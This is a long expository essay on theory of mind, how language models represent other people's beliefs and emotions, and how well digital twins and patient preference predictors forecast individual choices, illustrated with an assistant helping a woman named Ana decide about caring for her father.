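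Simulation is also harder to define than it looks, and the definition matters for machines. One definition avoids two problems by requiring that a simulation have the job of resembling another mental state and that it reuse the mechanism that normally produces that state. Suppose Lisa sees a yellow banana and Tom pictures one. His image resembles her experience, but resemblance isn't enough, because a superhuman reasoner could produce the same image by working it out from a detailed knowledge of vision, and that would be theory. Susan Hurley therefore proposed that a simulation must reuse the original mechanism, as Tom reuses his visual system. Goldman objected that Tom also reuses his visual system when he pictures the Golden Gate Bridge, and then he isn't simulating Lisa.

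Mirror neurons looked like direct evidence of such reuse. In the early 1990s, researchers found cells in macaque brains that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches another individual do so. Vittorio Gallese and Goldman connected these cells with simulation in 1998, and others linked them to imitation and even language. The philosopher Pierre Jacob (2008) quotes the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's prediction that they would do for psychology "what DNA did for biology", and asks which mental abilities they would explain. Jacob and Marc Jeannerod had earlier imagined Dr Jekyll operating on anaesthetized patients and Mr Hyde making identical cuts in conscious victims. An observer who only mirrored the hand movements could not tell whether the intention was to heal or to torture. Jacob suggested that, contrary to what simulationists suppose, the observer may first work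 out what the agent intends, perhaps from the setting, and the mirror neurons then help predict the movements that will carry it out.

### Seeing what someone feels

Theory-theory and simulation theory both tend to treat other minds as hidden, something people have to get to from visible behaviour. The philosopher Dan Zahavi, in *Empathy and direct social perception*, rejects this as a description of our most basic dealings with each other. If Ana's father winces as he gets out of his chair, Ruth sees that he is in pain, apparently without inferring it or imagining having bad hips. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, also holds that people can directly perceive what others feel and intend, and interprets the mirror system without appealing to simulation. Because the same neurons have been used as evidence for rival accounts, their firing alone isn't enough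 to show which is right.

Jacob objected that if the wince is the pain, the account amounts to behaviourism, and a stoical man who keeps his face still would not be in pain. If the wince isn't the pain, Ruth perceives only the wince. Jacob added that people often need context to tell an expression of disgust from one of pain, so their access to the feeling can't be direct. Zahavi replied that access to a feeling can be direct and still depend on context, just as a wine expert needs years of training to notice certain flavours but still tastes them. Some defenders of direct perception answer the objection about the wince by saying that an expression is part of an emotion but not all of it. Ruth might then see her father's pain by seeing his wince, as someone sees a house by seeing its front.

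This is fairly convincing for a wince but much less so for Ruth's belief that it is Ana's turn. Zahavi and Gallagher write mainly about people who meet face to face, whereas Ana's assistant has only text and a calendar.

### Beliefs written out as rules

The nearest machine counterpart to theory-theory is a program with explicit rules about belief. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019) presents an early program of this kind that its designers called empathetic. Its formulas can express that a bus is crowded, that Alice believes it is crowded, or that the assistant believes that Alice believes it. To take her perspective, the assistant collects everything it believes she believes and reasons as though all of it were true. The assistant is empathetic enough for a task if the best plans it finds this way are the ones Alice would find for herself.

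Alice has panic disorder and avoids crowded buses, so she walks to work. Another bus has plenty of room, but she thinks it is always full. The assistant knows it isn't, so it can find a plan that she could not. She won't board the bus while she believes it is full, so the plan has to begin with telling her. The rules make this step explicit, and it would also be useful in Ana's case. Ruth may be planning the move because she thinks Ana is nearly well. If so, no arrangement will satisfy her until someone corrects that belief.

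Forty people rated written scenarios of this kind on a five-point scale. They gave the assistant an average of 4.21 for taking Alice's perspective, and gave 1.72 to a comparison system that assumed she shared its view of the world. Shvo and McIlraith call the second system "sympathetic", by which they mean this projection rather than concern for her. People make the same mistake when they simulate someone carelessly. The system was also a weak comparison, since it recommended a crowded bus to Alice, who has panic attacks on crowded buses.

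The researchers supplied Alice's beliefs and her goal, and assumed that the assistant had an accurate idea of her preferences. For Ana's family, finding these things out would be most of the work. The logic also idealizes people by assuming that anyone who believes one thing, and believes that a second follows from it, also believes the second. Suppose Ruth knows about the operation and knows that patients can't lift anything heavy for months afterwards, but has never connected this with getting their father out of the bath. The program would treat her as having drawn the conclusion and might leave it out, although it is probably the most important thing she could read.

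### Machines that start from themselves

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, base their account on simulation. In their mirror symbol hypothesis, a machine uses the same symbol for doing something and for watching someone else do it. For example, a robot might have a symbol for sinking into a chair exhausted, which applies both when the robot does this and when it sees Ana do it. Seeing her therefore brings back the robot's own experiences of exhaustion, and it infers that she wants to be left in peace, as it did then.

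For this to work, the robot needs drives that resemble human pain and hunger, as well as a comparable past. Otherwise it will read its own aims into her behaviour. It must also be able to tell itself from Ana, or it will merely take on her exhaustion. Bennett and Maruyama acknowledge that giving a machine such drives looks very difficult, but add that a machine without them could still learn something of what people feel by observing their reactions to pain and pleasure. That would be useful, but it is closer to building a theory than to simulating anyone. They specify such an agent but don't report building one.

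*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025), a master's thesis, gives a hint of what mirroring might do in practice. Wyrick trained small neural networks to choose the right move for Frog in a game where Frog and another player, Toad, can each get into distress by losing energy. In one network with two hidden layers of 17 units, four units in the first layer responded to either player's distress. One of them had an average activity of 0.003 when neither player was in distress, 0.054 when only Frog was, 0.039 when only Toad was, and 0.129 when both were.

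All four mirroring units fed a second-layer unit whose only positive connection was to "leap", a move that takes the player past rough ground and saves its energy. Two other units led to "help". One took its input from units that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, and the other combined these with three of the mirroring units. The route through mirroring alone therefore led to self-protection, much as an upset person might leave the room. This supports Bennett and Maruyama's requirement that a machine distinguish itself from others. Mirroring was also strongest early in training and declined as the network got better at the game. However, the network is tiny, and Wyrick traced the routes from its connection weights, which are better evidence of what could influence a move than of what did.

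### Finding an agent by imitating it

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a system that starts from a copy of another trained agent. They use "artificial empathy" to mean the task of identifying, by observation alone, which things in an environment are agents and what each is trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning is easier in one respect, because someone tells the machine whose actions to study. Without that information, a machine might mistake an apple falling off a table for an agent pursuing a goal.

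Their solution is to look for things whose behaviour the system could have produced itself, after some adjustment. They first train an ordinary agent on a game. It has an encoder, which turns a picture of the game into an internal state, and a transition model, which predicts the state that each possible action would lead to. A value network estimates how much reward to expect from each state, and a decoder turns states back into pictures. Training reduces a loss, a single number that measures how badly the agent is doing:

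loss = 0.0001 × picture error + 0.01 × transition error + value error

The new system copies this agent's encoder, transition model and value network, and then watches a different agent, called the expert. At each step it does the following:

1. It encodes the current picture as the expert might see it.
2. It predicts the state that each of the expert's possible actions would lead to.
3. It estimates how much the expert would value each result and turns these values into probabilities, so that better actions are more likely.
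4. It averages the predicted states, weighted by these probabilities, to get a forecast.
5. It compares the forecast with what the expert's environment looks like next.

Five terms make up the loss for this stage.

| Term | Weight | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 1 | The forecast differs from the state that follows |
| Entropy | 10 | The probabilities are spread over many actions |
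| Encoder change | 100 | The encoder has moved away from the original agent's |
| Transition change | 1,000 | The transition model has moved away from the original's |
| Value change | 1,000 | The value network has moved away from the original's |

The forecast error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The last three terms penalize the average squared change in the networks' weights. This keeps the system close to the agent it started from, which serves as its prior, or initial assumption, about what agents are like.

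The entropy term penalizes the system for explaining random movement as an agent's choice. Suppose the system gives one of four possible moves a value of 2 and the others 0. The probabilities are then about 0.71 for the best move and 0.10 for each of the others. Their entropy is 0.92, which adds 9.2 to the loss. The best forecast for something that moves at random gives each move a probability of 0.25, which has an entropy of 1.39 and adds 13.9. The system can therefore reduce its loss by concentrating on whatever seems to have a goal.

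Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food, each worth 1 point, while the expert had learned to reach the lower-left edge for 1 point. Both lost 0.01 points per step. The grid also contained a decoy that moved at random. The system watched the grid and then had to play the expert's game itself, using the values it had inferred. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's score. It is unlikely to have done this by copying the decoy or continuing to look for food.

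This is only indirect evidence that the system found the agent, because the test measured its score, not which of the two moving objects it treated as an agent. The test also compared the system only with a random walk and the expert. A comparison with a copy that started from random weights would have shown how much of the system's success came from having been an agent first. Kuhn and colleagues list other limits: the system could see the whole grid, there was only one decoy and one real agent, the expert's aims never changed, and the researchers chose a starting agent with a similar structure. They have not checked how sensitive the result is to the weights in the table.

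If simulation requires both resemblance and reuse, this system comes closer to it than any system with explicit rules. But the expert had the same kind of body as the original agent and operated on the same kind of grid. Ana's assistant has never been tired or made a promise to a dying parent, so a copy of it would be a poor starting point for modelling her. Self-other overlap training, which tries to make a language model's internal activity more similar when it processes text about itself and text about others, also requires a suitable "self" to start from.

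### What language models might be doing

Language models learned to continue text, without being given rules about belief or told to start from themselves. Much of what people write depends on what someone believes or wants, so a model that could track beliefs and wants would better predict the next words of a novel or a family quarrel. Such a model may have learned generalizations about people, as theory-theory would suggest. It also uses the same network to write every character's words, which sounds like the reuse in simulation. However, Tom was already using his visual system to see before he used it to imagine what Lisa saw. A language model's network has mostly written other people's words, so it is unclear what it would be reusing.

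Whichever method a model uses, some of its internal activity might represent what Ruth believes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for activity to represent something. The activity must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent it.

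Something can carry information about a thing without representing it. A car sits slightly lower on its springs when the tank is full, so its height carries information about the fuel, but the driver doesn't use it. The driver uses the needle on the dashboard to decide when to stop for petrol. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle points to "full" and the driver runs out on the motorway. Only the needle represents the fuel. A researcher who measured the car's height very precisely could predict the fuel level from it, but that wouldn't make the height a representation of the fuel.

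A probe is like that researcher. Bollepally and colleagues used one to read emotions from the activity of a small model, and it did about nine percentage points better than a classifier that looked only at the words. This meets the condition about information, though not for every distinction. The probe correctly told "afraid" from "terrified" 60.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the word-based classifier, at 61.4 per cent.

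The evidence that the model used this information is weaker. While writing its replies, the model gave each token (a word or part of one) in the emotional parts of a message 1.89 times as much attention, on average, as each token in the rest. Attention is the weight a model puts on each earlier token as it computes the next one. A high weight doesn't establish that the token changed the reply. Bollepally and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest altering the activity as a next step.

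They also checked whether the user's emotion, out of ten emotions, was still the closest match in the model's representation of its own reply. It was for 85 per cent of grateful users and for none of the devastated ones. As with the furious users, a calm reply doesn't prove that the model had lost track of the user's emotion, because its instructions to reply as a medical assistant in one or two sentences would encourage calm anyway.

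The condition about error is easy to misapply. One of the messages labelled "furious" was "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday", because the writer went on to explain what had happened to the cake. A probe that classified this message as hopeful would be wrong about the label, but the model would not have misrepresented anything, since nobody could detect the anger from the first sentence. The model would more clearly misrepresent something if it mistook Ruth's dry joke for anger and wrote an apology because of it.

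### Changing what a model represents

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it inside the model and seeing whether the output changes. Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang did this for beliefs in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one story of the kind they used, a barista fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The researchers could read from the activity of two seven-billion-parameter models whether the barista's belief about the milk was true, separately from what was in the jug. When they shifted that activity in the corresponding directions, the models' answers about what characters believed and would do also changed.

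In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activity of a Llama 2 chat model. When they changed these attributes inside the model, it gave different answers to the same request. They also built a display that showed users what the model had inferred about them and let them correct it.

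These studies come much closer to meeting all three conditions. The activity carries the information, changing the activity changes the output, and a changed state can be false, as when a model treats a young user as an old one. But a large enough change can affect a model in ways that its normal activity would not, just as a mechanic could make the car's height matter by jacking it up until the wheels left the ground. The evidence is better when a small change affects only the relevant answers, and when the mistakes a model makes without interference match errors in the state the probe reads.

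Chen and colleagues' result also means the person model in Ana's assistant extends beyond its saved notes. If she asks several questions about stairlifts and incontinence pads, the language model may infer that she is an elderly woman and answer accordingly. This inference would not appear in any file she could open and correct.

### Testing theory of mind

Behavioural tests don't require access to a model's internal activity. The best known is the false-belief test, which psychologists developed for children in the 1980s. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Most children pass by age four or five.

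In a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski tested language models on forty new stories of this kind. Each story came with three versions in which the character's belief was true, and with reversed copies of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight right, so it was unlikely to succeed by guessing or by always naming the wrong container. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognizing when someone had been tactless by accident, mostly because it did not commit to an answer, but it did well when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely.

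Small changes to the test items could spoil such results. In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered standard items so that the right answer changed. In one, a character looks at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program called ExploreToM to search for stories that models would get wrong, and found sets on which GPT-4o scored as low as 9 per cent. Because the program searched for failures, this score doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use. But it suggests that a high score on familiar stories was poor evidence of a general ability.

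All these models are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores don't show the limits of present systems. Ullman's reason for altering the items still holds. Models learn from text that includes the original tests and thousands of discussions of them, so a model could pass by repeating the usual answer without working out what anyone believes.

A model may also predict a belief correctly but fail to act on it. Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), call predicting what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and adapting to it "functional" theory of mind. They had models play simple games, such as rock, paper, scissors, against partners with very simple strategies. Models could often predict the partner's next move but still fail to choose the best reply, whereas a person who knew that her opponent always played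 rock would play paper.

Yuling Gu and colleagues found a similar gap with stories in *SimpleToM* (2024). In one story, Mary picks up a tube of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o was right 95.6 per cent of the time about whether the person in such stories knew of the problem, but only 49.5 per cent of the time about what they would do next and 15.3 per cent about whether their behaviour was reasonable. Both lower scores rose above 90 per cent when the researchers reminded the model of its own answer about what the person knew and told it to reason step by step about what the person was aware of. The reminder alone left both below 90 per cent. The model could usually tell what the person knew, but often didn't use this unprompted. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did considerably better without reminders, so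 the gap may have narrowed further since.

For a delegate, the functional test is the important one. Ana's assistant might correctly answer that her father doesn't know about the surgery and that Ruth tends to forward messages, and still write to Ruth about the stitches. A tester could vary the case as Ullman varied his stories. In one version, Ruth mentions that their father has opened a letter from the hospital and read it out to her. An assistant that had only learned to keep secrets would keep avoiding the subject. One that tracked what their father believes would recognize that he now knows, and would probably ask Ana whether she wanted to talk to him before anyone answered Ruth.

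## How well machines predict what a particular person would choose

An assistant that kept perfect track of what Ruth and her father believe would still have to predict what Ana herself would choose. Doctors need this kind of prediction when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. They usually ask a close relative what the patient would want, and researchers have measured how often relatives get it right.

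### How often relatives are right

Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a relative's prediction, researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who is well enough to answer, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes their 2006 review of sixteen such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and the people who would decide for them, usually relatives. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stops. Overall, the relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. People whom patients had chosen to decide for them were no more accurate than those the law would have chosen, and several studies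 found that doctors were less accurate. Another review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100.

It is unclear whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand helps relatives predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no gain, but the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which relatives who had had these discussions were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that the discussions mainly make relatives less likely to answer that they don't know, which is no improvement if they confidently give the wrong answer instead.

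A very simple rule predicted patients' choices as well as their relatives did. Shalowitz and colleagues predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the relatives 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than average. Even so, the rule matched the relatives although it made the same prediction for everybody and they could draw on everything they knew about the patient.

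### How often people agree with themselves

Relatives may not be to blame for some of their mistakes, because patients' own answers change over time. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found ten in which at least half of the patients changed their preferences. Patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis influenced these changes. An earlier review, cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found preferences more stable, with about 30 per cent of patients changing their minds.

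A person's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them. A man might say on nine days out of ten that he would want treatment after a severe stroke, and on the tenth, after a bad night, say he wouldn't. A predictor that doesn't know how he slept can be right at most 90 per cent of the time, by always answering "yes".

Researchers usually estimate this limit by asking people the same questions twice, often two weeks apart. If the man's answers on different nights were independent, two of them would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two yeses, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two noes). A predictor that always guessed yes would be right 90 per cent of the time, so self-consistency is only a rough guide to the limit. The calculation also assumes that he hasn't changed his mind for a reason. If he has since watched a friend recover from a stroke, his old answers are out of date, and a predictor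 that relied on them could be wrong every time.

### Being right about most people

A predictor can be right about most people without using any information about them as individuals. Suppose a hundred people in Ana's position must choose between getting a carer for their father and taking him in. Eighty choose a carer and twenty take him in. Two weeks later, 85 of the hundred would give the same answer again. One predictor always answers "carer" and is right about 80 people. Another uses information about each person and is right about 76, made up of 62 of the eighty and 14 of the twenty.

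| | Always "carer" | Uses personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy ÷ self-consistency | 94% | 89% |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0.41 |
| Correct about those who take their father in | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Raw accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Dividing it by self-consistency gives normalized accuracy, which allows for people's changes of mind but also makes the first predictor look nearly perfect. Correlation across people measures how closely the differences between people's predicted choices match the differences between their actual choices. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. If the prediction is the same for everyone, the correlation is undefined, but researchers may count it as 0. If Ana is one of the twenty, the first predictor will be wrong about her despite its higher accuracy.

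*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a similar result from a study of 200 patients and their representatives. In one scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke and no treatment. The representatives predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly, but always answering "the drug" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Only five patients refused the drug, and the representatives identified one of them. The study also reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance, with 1 being perfect agreement. It was 0.18 for this scenario and slightly below zero for one about joining a clinical trial.

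### Making a digital twin

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model set up to answer as one particular person would. Researchers usually make and test one as follows:

1. They collect material from the person, such as an interview or answers to a long survey.
2. They turn it into text. For a survey, this can simply list each question, the possible answers and the one the person chose.
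3. They put the text into the model's prompt, with an instruction to imitate this person, and add a new question.
4. They compare the model's answer with the person's own, which the model has not seen.

Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so a new prompt is enough to make a new twin. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further, either on one person's writing or on many people's answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) stresses that a twin always leaves things out, and suggests building twins from the survey panels that market research firms already hold. Ana's assistant would have her messages, which are more plentiful than survey answers. They are also harder to interpret, because people taking a survey all answer the same question, while Ana wrote "I'm fine" to stop her father worrying.

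### What the twins got right

In the best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each. The researchers used the transcripts to predict the same people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion. The original result was widely reported as 85 per cent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was normalized accuracy, and that simulations given only demographic facts scored about 70 per cent on the same scale.

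In autumn 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added several comparisons. The results below cover 150 survey questions. The right-hand column shows each result divided by the participants' agreement with their own answers two weeks later.

| Basis of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
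| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer scores 75 per cent after normalization, so a twin that is "92 per cent as accurate as the person" is less impressive than it sounds. But the personal material did help the twin with both sources close about two thirds of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. An ordinary statistical method did almost as well, at 72.6 per cent, though unlike the twin, it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of people. They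 report that the data collection and initial analyses took place before they founded the company.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put survey answers in the prompt instead of an interview. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic choices and other topics, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. Each person's "twin", a model prompted with that person's answers, then predicted their answers to questions the researchers had held back, mostly from classic experiments on how people reason. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, while the participants were 81.7 per cent consistent with their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 88 per cent. Random answers would have scored 72 per cent on that scale.

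In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.83.

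| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely changed accuracy but improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, and twins with all the data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the second pair gets the order right. An assistant might likewise predict correctly that Ana would do more for her father than most daughters would, but overestimate how much she would do.

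These results probably differ from those of Park and colleagues mainly because the questions were different. A person's opinions on politics and religion tend to go together, so knowing some helps to predict others, while the mega-study covered many unrelated subjects and used new material. The choice of model seems a less likely explanation, since Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement, but they did not try one as recent as Claude Opus 5.5.

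Published correlations can also measure different things. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each question. The original interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, which can give a high figure even when the twin uses no information about that person. If nearly everyone trusts doctors more than politicians, a twin whose answers show the same pattern will match most people's answers quite well.

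### How twins go wrong

In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own. Where personal data did change the answers, they stayed close to what demographic facts alone would produce, which Peng and colleagues call stereotyping. A twin of Ana might therefore answer as a typical woman of her age and income, even if it had all her messages.

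Park and colleagues found the same problem in twins built from demographic facts, but partly overcame it with interviews and surveys. Twins given only demographic facts gave the same answer as the person 61 per cent of the time and the same answer as a generic model 75 per cent of the time. For twins given both interviews and surveys, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. The spread of the answers also rose, from 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread.

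Accuracy also differs between groups. The mega-study's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. In the interview study, richer data reduced the accuracy gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people repeated their own answers, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. If Ana's promise matters to her for religious reasons, the smaller gaps by education and income would not reassure her much.

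Another problem is that twins' answers tend to be more sensible and better informed than those of the people they model. In *Twin-2K-500*, participants considered a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death that prevented a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused it, but only 4 per cent of the twins did. In Park and colleagues' experiments with economic games, twins similarly stayed too close to the choice that would earn the most money, and more personal data didn't correct this. A twin with this fault might predict that Ana would choose the carer because it is better for her health, and give too little weight to a promise to someone who has died.

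More data of the same kind soon adds little. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Using the interview and survey answers together raised accuracy by more than three points over either source alone, probably because each contained information that the other lacked. An assistant might therefore learn less about Ana from ten more years of messages about errands than from one conversation about why she made the promise.

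### A predictor for patients

The fullest proposal for using such predictions is the patient preference predictor in medicine. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea dates to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014. The predictor would use a survey of many people's wishes to estimate what an unconscious patient would want, based on the patient's age, religion and other characteristics. Critics objected that this would base the decision on other people's values.

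Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version they call the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own material, which might include emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices made in specially designed games. Relatives' answers could fill gaps. Developers could give medical material more weight than, say, shopping history by training the model on it for more rounds. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want the decision made, and how certain they were. Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Even if most young women would refuse further tube feeding, her own writing might indicate that she would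 accept it.

Earp and colleagues knew of no one who had built or tested a personalized patient preference predictor (P4). They argued that it would only need to be somewhat more accurate than relatives, whose accuracy they put close to chance. But a rule that ignores the individual already does as well as relatives, so a P4 should also have to beat that rule, particularly for patients who differ from the majority. The twin studies give mixed evidence that it could. The best result in the revised interview study came from fine-tuning on other people's answers to the same questions, an advantage that a P4 fine-tuned on one patient's emails would not have.

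*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if patients have left good evidence of their wishes, doctors can use it directly, and if they haven't, a P4 has nothing to learn from. The interview study suggests that there is also useful evidence that doesn't state a person's choice but helps predict it. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions, but gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Similarly, a patient who never mentioned feeding tubes might have written at length about her grandmother's last year. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that prediction matters most when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on the patient's values. Patients are also more likely to be divided in those cases, so the majority's choice is a poor guide.

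Two later tests used language models to predict the medical choices of synthetic patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on the decisions of 50 such patients, who chose between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. The patients were generated from the responses of people with a history of cancer. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* reported that earlier work had predicted average choices with about 70 per cent accuracy, and treated the prediction of individual differences as an open question. It generated its patients from a statistical model of decisions about kidney transplants. Synthetic patients like these weigh a fixed list of features, which wouldn't include every reason a real patient might have, such as turning down her brother's kidney because she couldn't bear to owe him anything.

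### Choices about other people

These studies provide little direct evidence on choices about a person's own relationships, such as whether to take in a parent. Their main results concern opinions, personality, purchases and medical treatment. The General Social Survey includes questions about family life, but it is easier to predict what Ana thinks daughters should do than what she will do about her father.

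The economic games come closer, because participants decided how to share real money or whether to trust someone. Personal data didn't improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given interviews and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average, and twins given demographic facts by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone was wrong by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so the predictions had room to improve. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when something is at stake. Peng and colleagues found that correlations were somewhat higher than average on social questions, including conflict and helping others, but lower where people felt pressure to give a respectable answer, as a daughter does when talking about her ageing father.

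Concern for relatives may be fairly stable. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on supporting those close to them stayed the same for 82 per cent, while the importance they placed on living longer stayed the same for 61 per cent. But more than three quarters rated this support as important at the start, so a predictor could do well on this question without knowing whom a person would support, or how.

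Relatives can also misjudge how much someone is thinking of them. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 75 per cent of patients chose not being a burden to others as a priority, compared with 59 per cent of family members. Living longer was a priority for 37 per cent of patients and 52 per cent of family members. These group totals don't show how well any one relative knew the patient, but they are a reason not to rely on Ruth's messages to learn what her father wants. He may care more about not being a burden to Ana than about living with her.

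In a direct test, researchers would ask people facing such a decision what they intend to do, have a twin predict their choice, and later find out what they did. They would also need to report how often guessing the most common choice for everyone would have been right. They still could not measure people's consistency by having them decide again two weeks later, because most people decide only once whether a parent will move in.

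## Acting on someone's behalf

Even if Ana's assistant could predict her choice perfectly, it might have no right to act on the prediction. People who decide for others usually use one of three standards: follow the person's instructions, choose as the person would choose (doctors and lawyers call this substituted judgment), or choose what is best for the person (best interests).

Suppose that before her operation Ana told the assistant to say yes whenever Ruth needed help with their father. If the assistant simply follows instructions, it will tell Ruth that he can move in. Suppose also that everything Ana has written suggests she would take him in, but only from spring, when she can lift things again. Under substituted judgment, the assistant should tell Ruth that he can move in then. If looking after him would exhaust Ana even after she recovered, the best interests standard favours a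 permanent live-in carer.

The standards are less definite than this suggests. When Ana gave the instruction, she was probably thinking of lifts to the optician, and a sensible person wouldn't read it as permission to rearrange her life. Instructions also go out of date. In 2003 an English judge ruled that doctors were no longer bound by a young woman's signed refusal of blood transfusions. She had signed it as a Jehovah's Witness, but had since become engaged to a Muslim and agreed to convert, and was now too ill to speak for herself.

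An assistant using substituted judgment has to decide which of Ana's possible choices to imitate. She might say yes within a minute on a bad evening, but ask for a delay after thinking about it over a weekend. The best interests standard covers more than health. In England and Wales, anyone deciding for a person who lacks mental capacity must consider that person's wishes, beliefs and values, so Ana's promise would count under this standard too.

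But Ana has capacity, and under the same law an unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks it. Courts and hospitals use the last two standards mainly for people who can't decide for themselves. For an assistant that can phone her, substituted judgment is probably most useful for interpreting her instructions and best interests for deciding when to warn her, but neither standard gives the assistant a reason to overrule her.

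### Prediction and consent

A Minnesota surgeon had a patient's consent to operate on her right ear. While she was unconscious, he found that her left ear was worse, so he operated on that one instead, and did it well. In 1905 the state's supreme court held that this was battery because she hadn't agreed to it, even though the surgeon may have been right that she would have.

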